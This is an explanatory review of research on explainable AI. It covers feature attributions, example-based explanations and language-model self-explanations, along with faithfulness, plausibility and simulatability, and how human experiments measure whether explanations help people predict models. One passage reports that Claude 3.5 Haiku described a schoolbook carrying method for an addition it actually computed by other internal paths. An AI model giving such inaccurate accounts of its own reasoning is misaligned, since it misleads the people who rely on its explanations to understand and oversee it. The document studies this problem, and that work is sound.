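# Do explanations of AI decisions help people, and does it matter if the explanations are inconsistent?

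## What is an explanation of a model's decision, and what should it do for a person?

An explanation of an AI model's decision is anything a person receives as the reason for the model's output. It may be a few highlighted words, a similar past case, or a paragraph of text. Explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, exists because modern models compute their outputs from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, but the people who use the models still have to decide what to do with the outputs.

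Most researchers use the word "explanation" for whatever a system gives as a reason, and use experiments to find out what effect it has. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) are stricter. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review written for the US defence research agency DARPA, they hold that a text or diagram is only a candidate explanation until it has a good effect on a particular person. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, acknowledge that there is no agreed formal definition. They add that many systems, such as postal sorting machines, need no explanation, because their mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. They think explanations are needed when people cannot specify in advance everything they want from a system. For example, a bank that wants to lend fairly cannot list and test for every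 form of unfairness, so someone has to look at the system's reasons.

Language models can write explanations for their answers, but an explanation for one answer can contradict another answer. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example. Someone asks a model whether sparrows can fly, and it answers yes, explaining that "all birds can fly". The same person then asks whether penguins can fly, and the model answers no. Both answers are correct, but a reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to say that penguins can fly.

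Real models do this too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The model answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

### Kinds of explanation

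A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A text of *n* words gets *n* scores, which an interface usually displays as highlighting. On the sparrow question, "sparrows" and "fly" might be highlighted darkly and "can" faintly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute the scores. One is to delete or mask words and record how much the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model that imitates the original model on inputs similar to the one being explained. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Scores for single words cannot show that two words mattered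 only in combination, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

An explanation can also point to similar examples. The person who asks about sparrows might see that the training data contained the question "Can robins fly?" with the answer yes. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this approach with feature attribution, which splits a prediction into amounts that belong to the features and add up to the prediction. Example attribution instead puts weights on the training examples, so that the weighted sum of their known answers equals the prediction. In an experiment in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), participants judged a person's income, among other things. Some of them saw two similar people from the training data, with the model's prediction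 and the true answer for each. Such examples can show that the model was wrong about a similar case, which a list of feature scores cannot show.

The remaining kinds are self-explanations, which are reasons a language model writes for its own answer. A post-hoc explanation gives the answer first and then the reason, as in "Yes. All birds can fly." A chain-of-thought explanation gives the steps first, as in "Sparrows are birds. All birds can fly. So the answer is yes." A language model generates each word from the text before it, so the steps in a chain of thought can affect the answer, while a post-hoc reason cannot. Sun warns, however, that even a coherent chain may only rationalise an answer that other factors determined.

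An explanation's appearance does not show how it was produced. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a kind of self-explanation in which the model names the words that were important to its decision. Given the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", a model might name "boring" as the word behind its negative verdict. This looks the same as a feature attribution, but no one has measured the word's effect on the verdict. The model generated the word the same way it generates any other text.

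All of these explanations are local, meaning they concern a single decision. A global explanation would describe how the model behaves in general. But people usually use a local explanation to predict what the model will do in the next case, and the reader of the sparrow answer goes wrong at that step.

### Plausible, faithful, simulatable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) with how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output (faithfulness). They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason. If the reason is convincing but played no part in the forecast, the judge may be worse off than with no reason.

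A third quality is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which someone who has a model's explanations can correctly predict its outputs. The prediction may be about the same input that was explained (forward simulation) or about a changed or related input (a counterfactual). The penguin question is a counterfactual for the sparrow explanation.

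An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. Chen, Zhong and colleagues observe that a print-out of a model's raw weights, the numbers it computes with, is perfectly faithful because it is the model, but that a human reader can predict almost nothing from it. The Casablanca answer is coherent and its background facts are correct, but it leads the reader to a wrong prediction about pork belly.

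A fluent explanation can also be false about how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. But when asked how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Written explanations are not always false. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written reasoning included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal activity that matched this step.

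The addition case also shows that researchers define faithfulness differently. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness. On a common test, an explanation is faithful if some predictor, possibly another computer program, can recover the model's outputs from it. Simulatability adds the requirement that the predictor be human. The story about carrying the 1 does rather well on this test, because anyone who believes it will expect the correct sum and will be right whenever the model adds correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's process, so by their definition the story is unfaithful. It seems better to keep simulatability and faithfulness separate, because a person can predict a model well from a wrong account of how it works.

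The sparrow case alone therefore does not settle whether the explanation was unfaithful. The model may have used a rule about birds with a list of exceptions, and the explanation may have left the exceptions out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such gaps in every explanation, because an explanation approximates a more complicated process and loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it that way. They also want the measurement to exclude human opinion, because a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

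Plausibility and faithfulness can still be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that, on two datasets, models whose explanations scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher on a test of faithfulness. The evidence is thin because the sample was small and the plausibility ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o, rather than from people.

### Mental models

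A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they carry from one case to the next. Mueller and colleagues say that a good one helps people interpret and predict the system, mentally simulate it, and know its limits. Explanations help form this model, but so do instructions and experience using the system.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues express the idea mathematically. They represent a person's mental model, formed after seeing an input, an output and an explanation, as a function *h*. For each new input, *h* gives the output the person expects, or a blank if the person has no expectation. Someone who reads the explanation "all birds can fly" expects the model to answer yes to both "Can eagles fly?" and "Can penguins fly?", so *h* is yes for both. For "Can salmon swim?", *h* is blank because the explanation has no bearing on the question. The mental model is good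 to the extent that its non-blank entries match the model's actual outputs.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) uses the term "mental model" for a different function, *m*, which assigns true or false to each input according to whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. One function can be much better than the other. Suppose a doctor learns that a diagnostic program reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a certain kind of shadow. The doctor's *h* is now excellent for such X-rays, but *m* has not improved unless the doctor also knows how often that shadow really means pneumonia.

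### Three benefits

An explanation might help a person predict the model's behaviour, make better decisions when using the model, or accept and reject its advice appropriately. Sun names these as three goals that researchers test separately.

Predicting a model means anticipating its output, whether or not that output is right. Mueller and colleagues expect a successful explanation to let users foresee the system's failures as well as its successes. Users mostly need prediction for some other purpose, but it is the goal for an auditor who wants to know how a lending model will treat a certain group of applicants. Researchers often judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adopts simulatability for that reason.

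An explanation can improve a person's decisions without improving their understanding of the model. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more sensible than the punctuation, so they accept the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

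Relying on the model only when it is right is harder to tell apart from deciding well, because both affect the same score. If a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person who copies every answer scores 80. Another person who accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones also scores 80, but only this second person has shown any ability to tell good advice from bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the accuracy of a person and an AI together can rise because the person accepts more of the correct advice or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and that accuracy alone cannot show which.

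Raees and Papangelis (2026) review the terms for this third benefit in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Blindly following an accurate system does not qualify, even if it leads to good decisions. Chen, Liao and colleagues set a slightly gentler standard, under which a person should follow the system when it is *likely* to be correct. That seems fairer to someone who follows good advice that turns out to be wrong. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is behaviour, and a person may distrust a system but still have to use it.

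The DARPA programme for which Mueller and colleagues wrote expected explanations to produce better mental models and better performance, which would in turn produce appropriate trust. Each of these steps is an empirical assumption, and an explanation might provide one benefit without the others.

### The claim about consistency

Chen, Singh and colleagues argue that explanations should be consistent across related questions, so that a person can predict the model's answers to more than one of them. A related claim is that inconsistent explanations hinder people trying to understand a model, because what they infer from one explanation fails on the next case. "Inconsistent" has several meanings in this research. In the sparrow example, the explanation of one answer conflicts with the model's answer to a related question.

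## How do experiments test whether an explanation helps?

Only an experiment with people can show whether conflicting explanations do harm, because comparing a model's explanations with one another can show only that they conflict. Participants in these experiments range from doctors making diagnoses to crowdworkers choosing meals for imaginary aliens, and the experiments measure different benefits.

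### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. At the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might make diagnoses with and without a program's explanations while researchers record their errors, or students might use a system that gives homework hints and then take a test. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to measure how much explanations written by people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation directly tests whether the system does what it is meant to do, but it takes a lot of time and each result concerns a single application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers who study language models rarely do it.

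Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on lay people, using a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Researchers can recruit more participants for less money and control conditions such as time pressure, but the results may not carry over to the real task. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and warn that even slight differences between the test task and the real one can invalidate the findings. They draw on *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), who found that people may prefer one explanation in a simulated task and another in a real application.

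Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score an explanation on a formal property that they take as a sign of quality, such as how few features it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is appropriate when human experiments have already validated that type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Counting how often a model's explanations contradict each other would be a functionally-grounded evaluation. The count is evidence about helpfulness only if human experiments have shown that people do better with fewer contradictions.

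### The main tasks

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts what the model will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that the participant should also see the explanation for that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the procedure, because many explanations reveal the output they explain. One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test had four steps:

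1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's prediction for each, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They made a second round of predictions about the same new inputs.

Hase and Bansal then compared accuracy in the two rounds of predictions.

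In counterfactual simulation, a participant sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, Hase and Bansal showed participants the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive, and asked them to predict its classification of "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Participants answered a set of such questions without explanations, then again with an explanation of each original classification. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a harder version, in which participants work out what change would produce a given output. Hase and Bansal found it more practical to ask for predictions, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task in the same way.

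Both simulation tasks measure how well people can predict the model's output. Counterfactual simulation matches the claim about inconsistency more closely, because participants must apply an explanation of one case to a related case, as the reader of the sparrow answer does with penguins.

In a third task, called verification, participants receive an input, an explanation and an output, and judge whether the output follows from the explanation. For example, if the input is "Can sparrows fly?" and the explanation is that all birds can fly, they should accept "yes" and reject "no". This task tests whether people can understand and apply an explanation, which they must be able to do before they can use it to make predictions. But it does not directly measure any of the three benefits, because a person can do it perfectly with an explanation unrelated to how the model behaves.

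Participants can also make decisions with a model's advice. For example, they might see the model's verdict on whether a review is fake, then make the final decision themselves. Researchers measure the accuracy of these final decisions and usually hope it will exceed both the person's accuracy alone and the model's. To measure appropriate reliance, they have to look separately at the cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. But according to Rong and colleagues, researchers commonly measure trust by how often participants agree with the model overall, which mixes the two kinds of case.

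Finally, participants can rate explanations or choose the better of two. Hase and Bansal had participants answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Such judgments measure plausibility, and they may be a poor guide to whether explanations help. For the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They found no evidence of a relationship, but they could not rule out a modest one.

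People's ratings of their own understanding and trust have similar problems. Rong and colleagues report that participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. Participants in another experiment said they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is prediction accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. Suppose 40 people each predict a model's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions without explanations, and get 496 of the 800 predictions (62%) right. Another 40 people predict the model's answers to the same questions with explanations, and get 544 (68%) right. The uplift is 6 percentage points.

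Now suppose that researchers compare two kinds of explanation but leave out the group without any. People who see written reasons predict 68% of the answers, and people who see highlighted words predict 64%. Written reasons seem to be the better explanation, but the effect of either kind depends on a number that nobody has measured:

| Accuracy without explanations | Uplift from written reasons | Uplift from highlighted words |
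|---|---|---|
| 60% | +8 points | +4 points |
| 66% | +2 points | −2 points |
| 72% | −4 points | −8 points |

If people predict the model correctly 72% of the time without an explanation, then both kinds of explanation made them worse at it, and the researchers have recommended the less harmful one. Rong and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that only compare explanations with each other, because one explanation always comes out ahead but the studies don't show whether having an explanation helps overall.

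If an experiment doesn't measure how well people predict a model's answers without an explanation, comparing their scores with chance is a poor substitute. Random guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions, but people also use what they know about the subject and about AI models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants correctly predicted 76% of a model's answers to one type of follow-up question before they saw any explanation, and 82% afterwards. For another type, the figures were 36% and 40%. The 82% is high mostly because those answers were easy to predict even without an explanation, and the 40% is a small improvement even though it is worse than guessing.

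*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also points out that Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran their simulation test only with explanations. They measured simulation precision, which is the share of counterfactuals on which the output inferred from an explanation matches the model's output. Because they had no results without explanations to compare against, simulation precision does not measure uplift.

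A good baseline differs from the main condition only in the explanations. In Hase and Bansal's test, participants saw the same examples and the same model predictions in both rounds, so the examples alone could not have caused an improvement. Some researchers also give one group random explanations, in case people respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Uplift can be negative, because an explanation can lead people to change a correct prediction. It can also differ between predictors. When *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used language models in place of people, one set of explanations helped the weak models but made the strong ones less accurate.

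### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation leaks if it reveals the model's output. "Sparrows can fly because they have wings" leaks the model's answer to "Can sparrows fly?", so anyone who reads it will predict that answer correctly, even if they learn nothing about how the model will answer other questions. Some feature attributions leak too. LIME's display usually includes the model's predicted probability, which makes forward simulation trivial if participants see the explanation of the input they are asked about.

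Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for leakage. They trained a language model to predict another model's outputs, and counted an explanation as leaking if this predictor could work out the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They then calculated the uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the plain average of the two:

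leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (uplift from leaking explanations + uplift from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. These raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, an uplift of 30 points, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. Across all 100 explanations, the uplift is 26 points (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10). The leakage-adjusted score is 10 points because it weights the two groups equally (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10).

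Correcting for leakage can reverse the conclusion about whether explanations help. With one method's explanations, Hase and colleagues' predictor got 93.7% of the outputs right, but the method's leakage-adjusted score was −15.8 points, and its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, which is unsurprising because a good reason for an answer usually points to the answer. However, *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%.

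Leakage also affects ratings. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. More recently, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested an "explanation" that only names the class the model predicted. It beat every genuine method tested when the researchers hid the real class names from the language models that made the predictions.

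Counterfactual simulation largely avoids the problem, because the explanation is about the original input and participants predict the output for a changed version. But if most of the changes don't affect the output, participants can score well by repeating the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore chose their items so that the output changed half the time.

### Predicting the truth instead of the model

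Participants in a simulation test may answer the question themselves and assume that the model gives the same answer, which works well if the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal's models classified 81% of the reviews and 83% of the incomes correctly, so someone who always knew the right answer could have scored about the same on a random sample without knowing how the models worked.

Comparing people's predictions with and without an explanation does not fully isolate what they learned about the model. The explanation may contain facts that help them answer the question themselves, which also helps them predict the answers of an accurate model.

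Outside knowledge can also hide the harm from a bad explanation. A participant who reads the explanation "all birds can fly" but knows that penguins cannot may well predict correctly that the model will say penguins can't fly. The experiment would record a success, even though the explanation supports the opposite prediction.

Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by choosing inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on half. Someone who always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%. They told participants about this balance and checked that they understood it. However, participants saw far more errors than ordinary users of the same models would, so their accuracy in the test does not predict their accuracy in everyday use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer rather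 than give their own. Such instructions probably help, but what participants know about the true answer can still influence their predictions.

### Order effects, small samples and the choice of participants

People who answer first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round of their experiment to the explanations alone. That seems too strong, because by then participants had studied the examples twice and were seeing the questions for the second time. The experiment had no group that went through both rounds without explanations, which would have shown how much practice contributed.

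The order of the cases matters too. Rong and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first.

Researchers can avoid the practice problem by putting each participant in only one condition. Just over 55% of the papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed used this design, while about 30% put every participant in all conditions and about 15% mixed the two. Separate groups require more people, who are hard to recruit if they have to be experts. One medical study in the review had fourteen medical professionals and another had five radiologists, whereas studies of the general public sometimes had more than a thousand participants.

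Small samples give imprecise estimates. In the invented study above, with 800 predictions in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift of 6 points would run from about 1 to 11 points if all the predictions were independent. Predictions by the same person are not independent, so the true interval would be wider. Hase and Bansal divided 32 undergraduates among ten combinations of dataset and explanation method. Their intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so they could not have distinguished an uplift of 6 points from zero. Most of their results therefore leave open whether the explanations helped.

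Students and crowdworkers are cheaper to recruit than doctors or pilots, but they may respond differently to explanations. Rong and colleagues report that Paleja and colleagues found explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. An experiment on novices alone would have shown the benefit but not the harm to experts, the people most likely to use such a system at work.

### Length and new concepts

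Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes an explanation easy or hard to use. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a list of rules, such as one that prescribed dairy or vegetables for an alien that was calm, or that was grumpy in the rain. There were three tasks: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules (simulation), checking a recommendation against the rules (verification), and judging whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether a recommendation was good (counterfactual).

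The researchers varied the length of the explanations, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, whether or not it has a name. In an earlier experiment, the same group called an alien "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news, and then used "windy" in later rules (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*).

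Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers but kept only 367 for the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. New concepts slowed people down the most. Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Increasing the rules from two lines to ten added about 10 seconds. The effect of longer rules was statistically significant for only one of the two topics, meals and medicines, and the paper's text and table differ on which. Repeated conditions made little difference.

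Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time, although the researchers had expected names to save time. Narayanan and colleagues had found the same effect with 600 other recruits, so the result is probably not a fluke. Readers may be slower because they have to look up the definition in one line and apply it in another.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect this is why the added difficulty slowed people down instead. Participants did make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and they usually took longer to answer them.

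People were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took them longer to use. On a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), each new concept raised the difficulty rating by about 0.2 and each extra line by 0.05. Crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may dislike whatever slows them down, and these ratings don't necessarily show that they can recognise a good explanation.

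The experiment had no condition without explanations, and one would not have made sense, since participants could not have known what an alien eats without the rules. The experiment therefore shows which rule lists are easier to use, but not whether explanations help. The recommendations also did not come from a real model. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules alone determined the right answers, so participants never saw an explanation that failed on the next case.

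### What researchers measure, and how often

Researchers more often ask people what they think of explanations than test what people can do with them. Rong and colleagues group the measurements in the 97 papers they reviewed under four headings, and a paper can appear under several. They list 48 under usability, which includes satisfaction, mental effort and ease of use, and 31 under trust. Only 25 tested understanding with a task such as forward simulation, and another 22 asked people how well they thought they understood the model. About 20 measured how well people and the AI performed together.

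Most research on explanations does not involve people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of academic publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest (0.7% of the 18,254) had evaluated an explanation method on people.

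The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues read only papers that combined a word such as "human" or "user" with one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. That figure is probably a better guide to the work that other researchers read most, while 0.7% is best treated as a lower limit for the whole field.

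Suh and colleagues found 128 evaluations, many of them weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

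## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations have usually helped people predict what a model will do only slightly or not at all, although a few kinds have helped a lot on particular tasks. Experiments before 2025 mostly tested models that estimate a number or sort inputs into classes. Studies of the reasons that large language models write for their own answers are newer and less common.

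### Models simple enough to calculate

People can predict a model well if the explanation is the whole model and the model is short. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first two, participants practised on ten New York apartments and then predicted what a model would estimate as the selling price of others. One version of the model used only two features:

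price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet, the estimate is $630,000. Some participants could see this formula while they made their predictions, and others had only the examples from practice. Two more groups had a version of the model with eight features, one with the formula and one without. For the ordinary apartments in the test, the two versions' estimates matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

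The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including some who had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output most accurately. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. The eight-feature formula was a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, but it seems to have given people more information than they could use.

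Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 participants to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. Participants were less accurate when an answer required more operations.

Predicting the model better did not make people better at judging prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who had seen the model's formula made price estimates closer to this inflated figure than those who had not. The researchers suggest that people without the formula wrongly expected the model to allow for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower figure and kept their own estimates near it.

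The researchers also suspected that the formula distracted people from the layout. In the fourth experiment, a warning that the layout was unusual removed most of the difference between the groups. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

### Highlighted words, rules and similar cases

An explanation has to leave out most of a neural network's computation, because nobody can work through it by hand. In an experiment with film reviews and incomes, Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME gives weights to the most important features. Anchor gives a rule, such as that the model's output is very likely when a certain word is present. The prototype method shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the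 output flips. The composite method combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two columns of numbers group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
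|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME helped people predict the income model's outputs and that the prototype method helped in counterfactual simulation. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 points for the prototype method. The table also contains twenty comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. Both findings need to be repeated in a larger study before anyone relies on them.

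If LIME does work better for incomes than for reviews, one likely reason is that every income record lists the same kinds of facts about a person. Someone who learns that the model weighs one of those facts heavily can use this to predict its decision on the next record. Learning which words mattered in one review helps less, because the next review will mostly contain different words.

Participants' ratings of the explanations did not reliably indicate which ones helped them predict the model. The composite method received some of the highest ratings, 4.5 out of 7 for reviews and 5.1 for incomes, but it raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points. The prototype method had the lowest rating for incomes, 4.2, but it was the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual simulation.

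One of Hase and Bansal's examples suggests why ratings of explanations didn't match their usefulness, though they don't give a reason themselves. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this verdict. That may look like a good reason and so earn a high rating. Participants then had to predict the verdict on "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". This sentence didn't contain "bittersweet", so the rule didn't help them predict the new verdict, which was negative. After participants had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right, and no method made predictions more accurate than they had been before the explanations.

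Explanations helped more when they covered the words that changed. For the review that began "Pretty much sucks", LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which stayed in the edited review, and negative weight to "sucks", which was replaced with "bothers". This suggested that the model would still classify the review as positive, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, people got 5 of 6 predictions right, up from 3 of 6.

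Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the explanations when they needed it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore gave people more help. Their 173 crowdworkers spent about 90 minutes with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and saw one test review after every two practice reviews. They could also edit each review and watch the model's verdict and confidence change. During practice, the highlighting changed too. People can spot fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while the models manage almost 90%, so participants could not predict the models well by giving their own opinion.

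Explanations still did not help participants predict the models' verdicts. One model was linear, so it added up a fixed weight for each word. Researchers often consider such models easy to understand. Participants who saw the weights as highlighting predicted 54.5% of its verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no highlighting. The other model was BERT, a neural language model from Google. Participants predicted 57.1% of its verdicts correctly without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant.

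The apartment model was also linear, and people predicted its output well, but they could see the formula and had only two weights to apply. The hotel review model had a weight for every word, and participants always made their prediction before they saw the highlighting for that review.

In a second task, Arora and colleagues asked participants to edit a review to lower the model's confidence in its verdict. This resembles the harder counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. One kind of explanation clearly helped. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then used it to highlight words and to list the 20 words most typical of each class. In a test without explanations, participants who had practised with the highlights and lists reversed BERT's verdict on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had practised without explanations.

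The same participants correctly predicted 55.7% of BERT's verdicts, slightly fewer than the group without explanations. They had learned something true about the model, but this didn't show in their predictions. Someone who knows a few words that push the model towards "fake" can delete them, but to predict the verdict they must also judge how those words balance against all the others. So when explanations don't improve people's predictions, people may still have learned something about the model.

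The editing results for other explanations were weaker. LIME and a method that uses gradients did not help people edit reviews for BERT in the test. The researchers report that word weights helped people lower the linear model's confidence by a further 3 points. They call this significant, but the confidence interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

### Highlighted images

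In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What season is it?" In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether seeing which parts of the picture had influenced such a model helped people predict its answers and failures. Arora and colleagues report that it did not. Hase and Bansal criticised the experiment because participants saw the explanation of the same case they were predicting, which might have given away the answer. But that would make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't account for the lack of benefit.

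Later work found that highlighting can help a lot with some images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowdworkers, of whom 723 passed their checks. There were three tasks, each with a model that sorted images into two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal.
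- **Leaves.** The model told apart two plant families whose leaves non-experts find hard to distinguish.
- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images in the experiment were ones it had got wrong.

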